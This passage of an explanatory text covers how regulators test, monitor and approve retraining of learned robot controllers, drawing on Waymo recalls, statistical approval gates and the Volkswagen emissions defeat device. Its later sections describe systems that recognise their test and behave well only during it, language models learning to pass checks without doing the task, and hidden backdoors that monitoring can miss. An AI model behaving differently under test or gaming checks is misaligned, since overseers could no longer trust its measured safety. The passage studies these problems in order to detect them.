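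Levy and Perl would handle mismatch with an onboard monitor that checks, in service, whether conditions are still inside the certified domain. If they are not, for example in extreme weather, the monitor starts a manoeuvre intended to minimise risk, such as pulling over. Any significant update to the system, or change in where people use it, requires a new test against the same limits. This deals well with conditions that someone thought to define and a sensor can recognise, such as fog, but a fog monitor would not detect the teenagers.

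Monitoring also produces traces from the conditions in which the robots are actually used. Two hundred delivery robots that each make 50 trips a day complete 300,000 trips in a month. If none fails, and the trips are close enough to independent, the bound is about one failure in 100,000 trips, far beyond what a test laboratory could show. The public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates, so monitoring can only tighten a bound that was already acceptable at the start.

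When a human supervises the robot, though, the logs contain unfinished traces like Younes's. An operator who takes control ends the trace before anyone can see what the robot would have done. If operators intervene in 300 of 10,000 trips and the other 9,700 go well, the failure rate on those 10,000 trips without human help could have been anywhere from 0 to 3%, before any allowance for chance. A regulator who counts the interventions as successes or drops them from the data will get 0%.

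## Keep, retrain or replace

Once a regulator has scored a batch of runs and put a bound on the failure rate, someone has to decide whether to keep, retrain or replace the policy. Keeping it means leaving the same weights in service under the same conditions. Retraining it means that the designer changes the reward or the training data and trains the network further, which usually preserves most of what the robot has learned. Replacing it means that the designer starts again with a different controller, such as a larger network or a hand-written program, and gives up the old policy's test record.

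### Keeping a policy under restrictions

A fourth option is to keep the policy but limit where or how the robot may use it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, did this in April 2026 after one of its empty cars detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the company restricted all 3,791 affected cars the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely.

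A restriction like this can take effect within hours, while retraining and retesting take much longer. But it works only if someone recognises the excluded conditions in time, and a flash flood may arrive before the weather warning. NHTSA recorded the restriction as an interim remedy and required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

A designer can also add a *fallback controller*, a simpler controller that takes over when a monitor detects danger. A shield replaces single actions, whereas a fallback controller stays in charge until the robot is safe. This helps with certification because an examiner can verify the monitor and the fallback without the policy's weights. Suppose a delivery robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, the monitor needs 0.2 seconds to react, and the fallback brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The robot's stopping distance is:

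$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 1.5 \times 0.2 + \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 1} \approx 1.43 \text{ m}$$

If the monitor triggers at any greater distance, the robot stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle, whatever the policy was about to do. A person walking towards the robot at the same speed would cover another 2.55 m before it stopped, so the monitor would have to trigger at about 4 m. On a busy pavement, the robot would hardly move. The TurtleBot can't brake, so it couldn't use this fallback.

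### Recommending, deciding and ordering

In ROVER, the regulator only makes recommendations, and Sakano and colleagues let the designer choose between refining the policy and switching to another model. A buyer can accept or reject a robot but can't make the designer change it. An authority can refuse or suspend an approval, or require a remedy for a product already in use. Even when an authority has these powers, the company often acts first. In the flood case, Waymo's own Safety Board decided on the recall four days after the incident.

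An order should normally specify a result, not a method. If an authority ordered the TurtleBot's designer to double the obstacle penalty, the designer could comply and the robot might still linger near obstacles. If the authority instead limited violations of the 50-step rule to 5% of runs, the designer could change the reward, add a fallback or replace the network. The authority could check the result without knowing which the designer chose.

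### ROVER's recommendations on its own results

ROVER has three rules for turning scores into recommendations. If the metrics are strongly negative, the recommendation is to improve the policy. If the worst violation is much more severe than the average one, this indicates a rare but severe failure. If all the metrics are near zero, no action is needed.

Sakano and colleagues also define severity bands for each robot. For the kart, a violation below −10 is severe and one above −5 is mild, while for the TurtleBot the limits are −0.5 and −0.1. The table applies these bands to the policies before retraining. The average score is TRV, which the revised version divides by the number of runs.

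| Rule | Runs passed | Average score (TRV) | Worst score (LRV) | Average violation (AVRV) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kart: speed limit | 30% | −0.13, marginal | −12, severe | −11.45, severe | Improve |
| Kart: return to track | 8% | −17.4, poor | −19, severe | −19, severe | Improve |
| Kart: wait to accelerate | 87% | −0.06, marginal | −2.14, mild | −1.56, mild | Put other rules first |
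| TurtleBot: sharp turns | 9% | −0.01, marginal | −0.03, mild | −0.01, mild | Improve |
| TurtleBot: time limit | 18% | −0.40, poor | −1.66, severe | −0.48, moderate | Improve |
| TurtleBot: obstacles | 45% | 0.02, good | −0.23, moderate | −0.14, moderate | Inconsistent |

The rules for accelerating and for sharp turns have the same pattern of marginal, mild and mild ratings, yet they led to opposite recommendations. Under the near-zero rule, the sharp-turn result needed no action, although 91 of 100 runs had failed. The researchers sensibly recommended improvement anyway, presumably because they looked at the pass rate, which isn't one of the three metrics the rules use. After retraining, the average sharp-turn score rose to −0.005, which counts as "good" even though 64 runs still failed.

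For the obstacle rule, the paper's text reports a recommendation to improve the policy, while the table's caption says the regulators gave the rule a lower priority.

The rare-but-severe rule has a different problem, which is that it can't detect a severe failure that happens only once, because the worst and average violation scores are then equal. After retraining, for example, the kart broke the track rule once in 100 laps, with a score of −19, which is severe by the paper's bands. A regulator could identify such cases by combining the worst score with the pass rate, which here are −19 and 99%.

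Sakano and colleagues expect the rounds to continue until the policy reaches a "desired compliance threshold", but they don't specify the threshold. They also give no criterion for replacing a policy, so a designer could keep retraining a hopeless one indefinitely.

### A procedure for deciding

The regulator should set a limit for each rule before the first run. For the kart's acceleration rule, it might allow violations in at most 10% of laps and require 95% confidence. It should then compare the upper confidence bound, not the observed rate, with that limit. The retrained kart broke the rule in 5 of 100 laps, which gives an upper bound of 10.2%, so the kart fails.

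Regulators can safely order more laps at this point if they planned for it, for example by allowing a second batch of 200 laps and giving each batch half of the permitted 5% error. The first batch then has a bound of 11.3% and fails. If the kart broke the rule in 10 of the next 200 laps, the bound for that batch would be 9.0% and the kart would pass.

If a policy fails, the regulator needs to know whether the failures are systematic, meaning they recur under an identifiable condition. It can repeat each failed run from the same starting state, say, 20 times. One repeat isn't enough. When *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) repeated 100 simulated robot runs from identical starting states, the total number of successes was the same, but 22 of the runs had a different outcome.

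Failures that cluster in time or place are also likely to be systematic. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists five Waymo cars that drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on one day in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, either because the software did not recognise the construction zone or because it gave priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and began updating the software on 16 June and resuming freeway service on 25 June. The first changes had not prevented similar behaviour in a different kind of construction zone, so a regulator should test a wider range of conditions than the one that produced the first failure.

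The next step is to estimate whether retraining can help. If a robot succeeds in 12 of 20 repeats, it can already do what the rule requires, and a better reward may make it do so more often. If it never succeeds, retraining is much less likely to help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*. Their system trains on its own successful actions, so it can learn only skills that it already performs at least partly. Retraining also cannot overcome hardware limits. The TurtleBot's scanner covers a half circle, so no amount of training will let it see a trolley approaching from behind.

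A regulator could combine these findings as follows.

| What the tests show | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| The bound is below the limit and no failure could cause serious injury | Keep |
| Failures share a condition that operators can recognise and avoid | Restrict now and retrain for that condition |
| Failures share an unavoidable condition, but the robot sometimes copes with it | Suspend and retrain |
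| Severe failures have no common condition | Add a verified fallback, or suspend |
| The robot lacks the sensors or actions it needs, or several rounds brought no confirmed gain | Replace |

The number of rounds in the last row is a matter of judgement, but the regulator should set it in advance, because otherwise each small gain becomes a reason to try another round.

### Is 95% better than 87%?

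After retraining, the designer has a candidate and a policy already in service. The kart kept the acceleration rule in 87 of 100 laps before retraining and 95 afterwards. Yu uses a formula that can test whether such a gain is reliable. If $k_i$ of $n_i$ runs succeed for policy $i$, then:

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{k_i+1}{n_i+2} \qquad w = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p_1(1-\tilde p_1)}{n_1+2}+\frac{\tilde p_2(1-\tilde p_2)}{n_2+2}}$$

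Here $w$ is the margin of error on the difference, at roughly 95% confidence. The formula adds one success and one failure to each policy's record, which makes it more accurate for small samples. For the kart, $\tilde p$ is 0.863 before and 0.941 after, and $w$ is 8.1 percentage points. The gain was 8 points, so the true difference could be from about zero to 16 points. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small sets of results, gives a p-value of 0.08.

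The difference is suggestive but not reliable. Yu's rule is stricter. It accepts a gain without further testing only if the gain is at least $1.5w$, which is 12 points here. If the gap stayed at 8 points, about 225 laps with each policy would be enough to meet this rule. ROVER's other five gains, of 22 to 91 points, would all pass on the existing 100 runs.

The regulator can often learn more from the same number of runs by pairing them. The TurtleBot drives to random targets, so a tester could send both policies to the same 100 targets. *McNemar's test* then uses only the targets where one policy passes and the other fails.

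Suppose the old policy fails on 13 targets and the new one on 5. If the old policy also failed on all five, retraining fixed eight failures and caused none, and the p-value is 0.008. If the two sets don't overlap, retraining fixed 13 failures and caused five, and the p-value is 0.096. The second result is also worse for safety, because the robot now fails on five targets it used to handle. Pairing would not help with the kart, which started every lap under the same conditions.

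### Gates that run without people

Yu's system, AgenticRobotics, automates this comparison. A language model runs the training in rounds and promotes a new policy outright if its gain reaches the $1.5w$ threshold. It puts policies with smaller gains through a paired test, and if there is no gain, it keeps the old policy.

The strict threshold followed a mistake in an earlier campaign, in which the system tried to raise the success rate of SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, from a reported 55% to more than 70% on ten simulated tasks. In round 2, the system promoted a policy made by combining the weights of other versions, after it succeeded in 63 of 100 runs. No policy beat that score in any round up to 26. When Yu evaluated the promoted policy over 1,200 runs, its success rate was 56.5%. The system had therefore been comparing new policies with a lucky score, and a policy with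 a true rate of 60% would have looked worse than the promoted one. Yu calculates that picking the best of 27 such scores overstates a policy's success rate by about 10 percentage points.

Repeated checking raises the error rate here too. If the system applied an ordinary McNemar test after every batch, it would promote 16% of policies that were no better, instead of the intended 5%. In Yu's simulations, a sequential test kept this rate below 1% and still detected a true 8-point gain 86% of the time, after 700 runs on average.

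But a strict gate can also reject real improvements. Yu compared several ways of choosing among eight versions saved during a single training run, using five tasks for selection and holding back five. Taking the final version gave a 60% success rate on the held-back tasks. The strict gate made almost no false promotions but averaged only 50%, and every other method that relied on measured scores also scored below 60%. Different versions did best on the selection tasks and the held-back tasks. Performance kept improving to the end of this run, which is the easiest case for taking the final version. Yu expects the comparison to reverse if training goes wrong late.

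A strict gate therefore favors the policy in service, whether or not it is safe. If the old robot injures people, waiting for conclusive proof that the new one is better could prolong the harm, so the regulator should first test the policy in service against a fixed limit and only then use a comparison to choose a successor. Yu also warns that a statistical gate is not safety certification.

Zhang and colleagues built a gate into a robot arm's ordinary work. Their system, ROBO-COP, uses a language model to divide a task between a learned policy and scripted movements. When failures keep recurring and it has enough useful recordings, it trains a candidate policy and tries it on the next tasks. The candidate must meet two conditions:

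$$\text{succ}_{\text{new}} \ge \text{succ}_{\text{old}} - \delta_{\text{task}} \qquad r_{\text{new}}(s) \ge r_{\text{old}}(s) - \delta_{\text{skill}}$$

Here succ is the share of tasks completed, $r(s)$ is the share of attempts at skill $s$ that the policy finishes, and the two δ terms are the largest drops the system allows. The second condition applies to skills gained in earlier updates that the candidate has attempted often enough. A language model also reviews whether the candidate has improved the skills it was trained for.

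Skills need to be checked individually because the old policy or a scripted movement takes over when the candidate fails. If the robot then completes the task, the attempt counts as a success in the overall rate despite the candidate's failure. A regulator testing a robot with a fallback controller has the same problem and should count how often the fallback takes over.

In simulation, the gate rejected 5 of 12 candidates. ROBO-COP then completed 73.8% of new test runs, compared with 64.8% for the same system with a frozen policy and 65.8% for a version that retrained on a schedule and adopted every result. On three of the four tasks where the gate had rejected the first candidate, the version that adopted every result did worse than the frozen one.

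These results support checking an update before adopting it, but the new policies account for only part of the 9-point gain over the frozen system. On the four tasks where ROBO-COP kept its original policy, it still scored 5.5 points higher than the frozen system, either because its stored advice differed or by chance. On three tasks that the original policy could already do alone, ROBO-COP adopted updates for two and averaged 80.0%, compared with 89.3% for the frozen system.

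The physical tests were small. In the one task where ROBO-COP adopted an update, success rose from 7 of 20 runs to 14 of 20 (p = 0.056, Fisher's test). The decision whether to adopt was based on only ten trials, in which a policy with a true success rate of 50% could easily score 30% or 70%.

Tolerances can also add up. If each update is allowed to score 3 points lower than the one before, ten updates could lose 30 points without any of them failing the check. A regulator should therefore compare each candidate with the version it originally approved as well as with the latest one.

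### When a retrained policy is a new product

AgenticRobotics is designed to treat every retrained policy as untested. When the weights change, it marks the policy's measured success rate as stale and will not rely on the policy unattended until someone measures the rate again, though no real campaign has yet triggered this rule. Lawmakers have been more lenient, partly because requiring full approval for every update would also delay safety fixes.

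The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count. The Machinery Regulation uses the term more narrowly, for an unplanned physical or digital change that creates a hazard or increases a risk and so calls for certain extra protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, so a warehouse that retrained its own robots could legally become their manufacturer.

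UN Regulation 156 covers software updates for vehicles. A manufacturer must have a certified system for managing updates, track which software version each vehicle has, and assess whether an update affects anything that an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must return to the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one. The manufacturer makes the initial assessment, so an authority may never examine an update that the manufacturer wrongly considers harmless.

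The US Food and Drug Administration offers makers of medical devices another approach, the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without applying again. A robot's designer could propose a similar plan, with fixed safety rules, a fixed number of fresh runs, a maximum failure rate and a paired comparison with the approved version. This would suit retraining because the regulator would approve the test in advance instead of trying to judge from a description whether a change is small. Even a small change in a network's weights can alter its behaviour in situations the designer never meant to affect.

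### Waymo and the school buses

A 2025 update to Waymo's software had this kind of effect. Drivers in Texas, as in other American states, must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children and stay stopped while its signals are active. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In August, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes led the software to classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car then drove on. The existing feature had not caused this behaviour before the update.

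Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report of one incident. By then Waymo's engineers were looking into the problem, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed a fix on all the affected cars. After the fix, the software no longer put clearing the way ahead of waiting for a school bus.

The school district in Austin, Texas documented 19 incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses and asked the company not to drive during pickup and drop-off times. On 24 November Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had complied and whether it would file a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that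 is right, a good overall record doesn't show that the cars obey a particular rule.

Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 cars. All of them already had the fix, so the recall did not change how they drove. Waymo reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

NHTSA ordered Waymo to provide information, although it had not ordered the recall. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked for video of every incident, the cars' planned paths and predictions, an explanation of their decisions, and all relevant design changes since March 2020. Failing to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day.

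Waymo cars still passed stopped school buses after the fix. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was loading children. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations, describes the incident in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports a further case on 25 March.

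Retraining the driving policy would not necessarily have prevented the January incident, since a person gave the wrong answer. A rule about the behaviour would have covered both causes:

$$G\big(\text{stopped for a school bus} \rightarrow (\text{speed} = 0)\ U\ \text{signals off}\big)$$

A car that has stopped for a school bus must stay stopped until the bus's signals are off. A regulator could check every recorded encounter against this rule, whether the fault lay in the predictions, the priorities or the remote assistance. Waymo's recall instead addressed one cause of the behaviour, and a company's cars can still break the rule for other reasons after it removes that cause.

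On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The incident counts don't show whether the cars were breaking the rule more or less often, because the number of encounters with school buses may have changed.

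*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and the first known incident in 2025 did not lead to a citation. If NHTSA has the number of encounters it asked for, it can check whether violations per encounter fell after the fix.

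## When the designer trains for the regulator's test

In ROVER, the regulator scores each retrained policy against the same rules that guided its retraining. A higher pass rate may therefore mean the robot has become safer, or only that it fits the test better.

An honest designer may optimise for a rule that leaves out part of what the regulator cares about. A designer may also keep submitting new versions until one passes by luck, or build a robot that recognises the test and behaves well only during it. The regulator needs a different defence in each case.

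### A dangerous robot that keeps the rule

Under ROVER's obstacle rule, a TurtleBot that comes within half a metre of an obstacle must move away within 50 steps:

$$G\big(d < 0.5 \rightarrow F_{[0,50]}\ d \ge 0.5\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres. The formula doesn't stop the robot from coming straight back, and the kart's track rule has the same loophole. Suppose the robot covers 3 cm per step and drives in a circle with a radius of 0.3 m, centred 0.4 m from a long wall. It comes within 10 cm of the wall, swings out to 70 cm and returns in about 63 steps.

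The circling robot spends about 38 steps of each loop inside the half-metre zone, so it can circle for a whole run without breaking the rule. Its robustness value is about +0.14. A robot that drives past the same wall once, staying 45 cm away for 60 steps, fails with a value of −0.05, even though anyone standing against the wall would prefer it to the circling robot.

A five-step hold, like the one in the turning rule, would not catch the circling robot, which stays outside the zone for 25 steps at a time. A limit of 50 steps near obstacles in any 200 would catch it, since it spends about 120 of every 200 steps near them. But that limit would still permit a quick pass 1 cm from someone's foot, so the regulator would need another rule to prevent that.

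ROVER's designers probably did not benefit from this loophole, since the circling robot would incur their obstacle penalty on every loop and never earn the bonus for reaching its target. The danger is greater if a designer uses the regulator's score as the reward, because training then favours anything that raises the score.

### When training searches for high scores

Wan and colleagues distinguish between using a score to choose among finished policies and using it to train one. When a regulator ranks policies that weren't trained on the score, its errors tend to average out. Training moves a policy towards whatever scores highest, so even one rare kind of run that scores well for the wrong reason can make the score useless. A score may therefore match human judgments on ordinary runs and still fail on the runs that training produces.

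The evidence for this comes mostly from language models. Wan and colleagues cite work on reasoning tasks in which models learned to pass a final check without doing the task. In other work, scores from a weak checker showed gains that independent checkers did not confirm, and the gap widened as training continued. According to the survey, nobody has yet measured this in robots.

Wan and colleagues propose a way to make it. A panel of checks that played no part in training scores the policy before and after, and the researcher compares the two gains:

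$$\text{share of the gain that transfers} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{training}}}$$

The TurtleBot's pass rate on the obstacle rule rose by 22 percentage points. Suppose the regulator had held back a rule about total time near obstacles, and the pass rate on that rule rose by 11 points, from 40% to 51%. The ratio would be 0.5, so half of the gain would have carried over. A negative ratio would mean the robot got worse on the held-back rule while its official score improved.

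With 100 runs per version, however, the margin of error on an 11-point gain is about 14 points, so the regulator would need more runs before relying on the ratio. The held-back rule must also measure the hazard differently from the published one, because a rule with the same loophole would confirm a false gain.

### Ten tries at the same test

Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe policy 5% of the time. If a designer submits ten unsafe versions and the regulator tests each with fresh runs, the chance that at least one passes is:

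$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

With 14 versions, the chance is better than even. This holds even when the designer makes each version in good faith to fix the last one.

To keep the total risk over ten attempts at 5%, the regulator has to reduce the risk per attempt to about 0.5%. If the test must rule out a 5% failure rate and allows no failures, this takes 104 clean runs per attempt instead of 59. The longer test also makes good robots less likely to pass. A robot that fails in only 1% of runs has a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure, but a 35% chance of completing 104.

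The regulator could instead use the same 100 starting positions every time. That removes much of the luck, but after a few rounds of feedback the designer may have trained the robot for those positions. Fresh runs are usually better, because the regulator can calculate the effect of luck and allow for it, but can't easily tell how far a designer has fitted a policy to a fixed test.

Repeated approval can also make a product worse. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a diagnostic program whose maker keeps proposing updates. They measured its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it was better on one measure and at most 5 percentage points worse on the other.

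In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns to decline. The results after 200 rounds, averaged over 50 repetitions, were:

| Approval policy | Versions approved, including the original | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 1.0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 9.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
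| Compare with the original | 2.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on errors | 2.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |

Comparing each update only with the latest approved version let both measures fall by about 7 points, although each step looked acceptable. Drug researchers call this gradual decline *bio-creep*.

A regulator that compares updates only with the original can approve a version that is worse than one it approved earlier. In another simulation, the original scored about 70% on both measures, and the proposed versions improved for a while before alternating between decline and improvement. Almost every proposed version beat the original, so the policy that compared updates only with it approved 43 versions and ended at 75%. The policy that compared updates with every approved version ended at 80%. A regulator should therefore also compare a retrained robot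 with the best approved version.

The last policy in the table also has an error budget, which Feng and colleagues set at an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds. Each proposal uses part of the budget until its test leaves the window. A maker can submit as often as it likes, but frequent submissions face stricter tests. For robots, this seems better than a fixed cap on submissions, which could block an urgent safety fix.

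The guarantee assumes that patients and data stay much the same. When Feng and colleagues let the relative quality of the versions change over time, the budgeted policy ended at about 63% on both measures, while the original scored 77%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) calls for approval methods that work when the data change. A warehouse robot would face similar changes whenever the operator rearranged the shelves. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

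### The car that recognised its test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently when tested. Regulators measured exhaust on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which the car follows a fixed speed profile. Volkswagen's software detected the test and turned the emission controls fully on, and reduced them in normal driving.

Researchers from West Virginia University found the discrepancy from outside by measuring exhaust on the road with portable equipment. In a notice in September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of breaking the law with software in cars from model years 2009 to 2015. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted pollution. In November the agency issued a second notice about larger engines that emitted up to nine times the limit.

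Road measurements showed that the cars polluted far more than the laboratory results suggested. Hills, cold air, hard driving and faulty parts can all raise emissions, so the measurements alone could not establish the cause, and someone had to read the code to find it.

Felix Domke, an independent researcher, extracted the software from an engine computer. In a talk transcribed on Amara, he describes a routine called the "acoustic function", which uses the car's speed, the engine's running time and other signals to detect the test cycle. He drove the cycle in his own Volkswagen Sharan and logged the data, which confirmed that the car had the routine.

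Domke then worked with Contag, Li and colleagues on *How They Did It*, which describes the exact conditions the software used to detect a test. They examined about 900 versions of engine software, covering eight years, and found a potential defeat device in more than 400. They also found a second family of defeat devices in Fiat Chrysler cars. According to UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*, manufacturers enabled the code by setting particular parameters. An inspector with the code but not those settings could not have told whether the device was active.

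A learned robot controller could recognise its test without containing any such routine. Suppose a designer trains a robot with a heavy penalty for coming close to obstacles in a simulated copy of the regulator's room, and a large bonus for speed everywhere else. The network may learn to drive cautiously in that room and fast elsewhere, yet an inspector would find no "acoustic function" in the weights. An honest designer could produce the same behaviour by accident by training the robot too much in one room.

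### Testing close to the official test

*Software doping* is computer scientists' term for software that works against the interests of its users or of society. *Is your software on dope?* (2017) proposed a series of formal definitions of "clean", or undoped, software. The simplest is too weak for the Volkswagen case because, as *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) explains, software that behaves properly only in or near laboratory conditions can still satisfy it.

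Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a stronger definition, *robust cleanness*. If a car's driving stays close to the official test, its emissions must also stay close to the official result. For a system that always responds in the same way, the condition is:

$$\text{if } |v'_t - v_t| \le \kappa_i \text{ for every second } t, \text{ then } |o' - o| \le \kappa_o$$

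Here $v_t$ is the official speed at second $t$, and $o$ is the amount of nitrogen oxides the car emits per kilometre in the official test. A dash marks the same quantities in the varied test. The two tolerances, $\kappa_i$ for speed and $\kappa_o$ for emissions, are part of a contract that the regulator or the manufacturer sets in advance.

The researchers tried this on a Nissan van, with tolerances of 15 km/h and 180 mg/km. The van emitted 180 mg/km on the official 20-minute cycle and 204 mg/km with harder acceleration, which was within the tolerance. Then they added a gentle wave to the speed, up to 5 km/h above or below the official profile, and emissions rose to 584 mg/km. The van's carbon dioxide emissions fell slightly, which suggests that the engine was not simply burning more fuel.

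This violates the contract, but it does not prove that anyone programmed the van to detect the test. The evidence comes from one van, and its result on the official cycle did not match its data sheet, probably because of calibration. A clean result would prove even less, because the definition covers everything the system might do and a tester sees only one run at a time. The definition also places no limits on behaviour outside the speed tolerance, so a manufacturer that knew the tolerance could cheat just beyond it.

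Human drivers add another difficulty because they can't reach every speed at exactly the right second. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) allows for small differences in timing as well as speed, and reports that stricter matching would have missed some of its doping cases. In one experiment, emissions almost doubled in the second half of a test, after the engine had warmed up, and the researchers found no physical explanation.

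Testers also need to know which variations to try. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) uses recordings of ordinary trips to build a simple model of a car's emissions, then searches the model for a speed profile that breaks the contract. For a 2020 Audi A6, the model predicted 86 mg/km on the official cycle and 182 mg/km on a nearby profile found by the search. For the 2021 successor, the worst profile after 100 searches raised the prediction only from 9 to 11 mg/km. The researchers left testing these profiles in the real cars for later work, so the results suggest what to test but don't establish doping.

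A robot regulator could use the same idea by moving each obstacle 10 cm, turning the robot's starting direction slightly and covering any markings on the floor. It should compare pass rates rather than paths, because even a good policy may go left around a box in one run and right in the next. If a robot passes 95 of 100 runs in the standard room and 70 of 100 in the altered one, the 25-point difference is well above the margin of error of about 10 points. The regulator can't tell from this whether the designer cheated or trained too narrowly. It can refuse approval in either case, but it would need to know which before imposing a penalty for fraud.

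### Public rules and undisclosed rooms

Sakano and colleagues want the exact formulas shared with designers. This should help with two limitations they list for ROVER: rules can be translated ambiguously, and the exchange between regulator and designer is lengthy. The argument for secrecy is that designers can train for, or detect, anything they know about a test. Contag and colleagues argue that standardised black-box testing created the opportunity for defeat devices.

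Both sides have a point, because a test consists of rules and scenarios. Volkswagen had to know the emissions limit to build a legal car, but it could cheat because it also knew the test's speed profile. A regulator can publish its rules and keep the rooms, obstacles and starting positions secret. Publishing a rule helps a designer find its loopholes, but it also lets everyone else find them and object. The Swedish authority could object to Tesla's speed margin only because it knew about the margin.

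Keeping test scenarios secret creates two problems. A designer can't fix a failure it can't reproduce, so the regulator should release each scenario after using it and draw new ones for the next round. Two makers may also face rooms of unequal difficulty. The regulator can reduce this second problem by publishing the method for drawing rooms, but not the draw. If it places six identical obstacles on 20 marked positions, there are 38,760 possible layouts. A designer can't know which hundred will come up, and one who trains on the whole variety has done what the regulator wanted.

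All of those layouts are still in the regulator's building, so a policy could recognise the test from the walls, the lighting or the absence of people. Some test runs should therefore take place in ordinary buildings. Car regulators have moved in this direction. On 25 September 2015, EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices, and Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reports that the agency added evaluations for this purpose to its own confirmatory tests. Many countries have replaced the old laboratory cycle with a more realistic one. It is still a single fixed cycle, as Biewer, Baum and colleagues note, but the new procedure also includes tests on public roads.

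Monitoring robots in service is a strong defence against test recognition, because a robot that behaves well only under test will misbehave in ordinary use, where anyone can measure it. Monitoring is less effective against a hidden backdoor, which may have no effect until its owner uses the trigger. The measurements should not depend entirely on the maker's software, since a designer willing to cheat on a test could also falsify a log. Monitoring can also be slow to reveal cheating, as Volkswagen's seven model years of affected cars show.

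If a robot does much worse in service than in the test, the regulator has a reason to ask for its internals. Under the EU's AI Act, this gap could help a notified body show that ordinary testing had proved insufficient. For a neural network, the training records may be more useful than the weights. The designer would have difficulty explaining records that showed training in a simulated copy of the regulator's test room, with a reward that applied only there.
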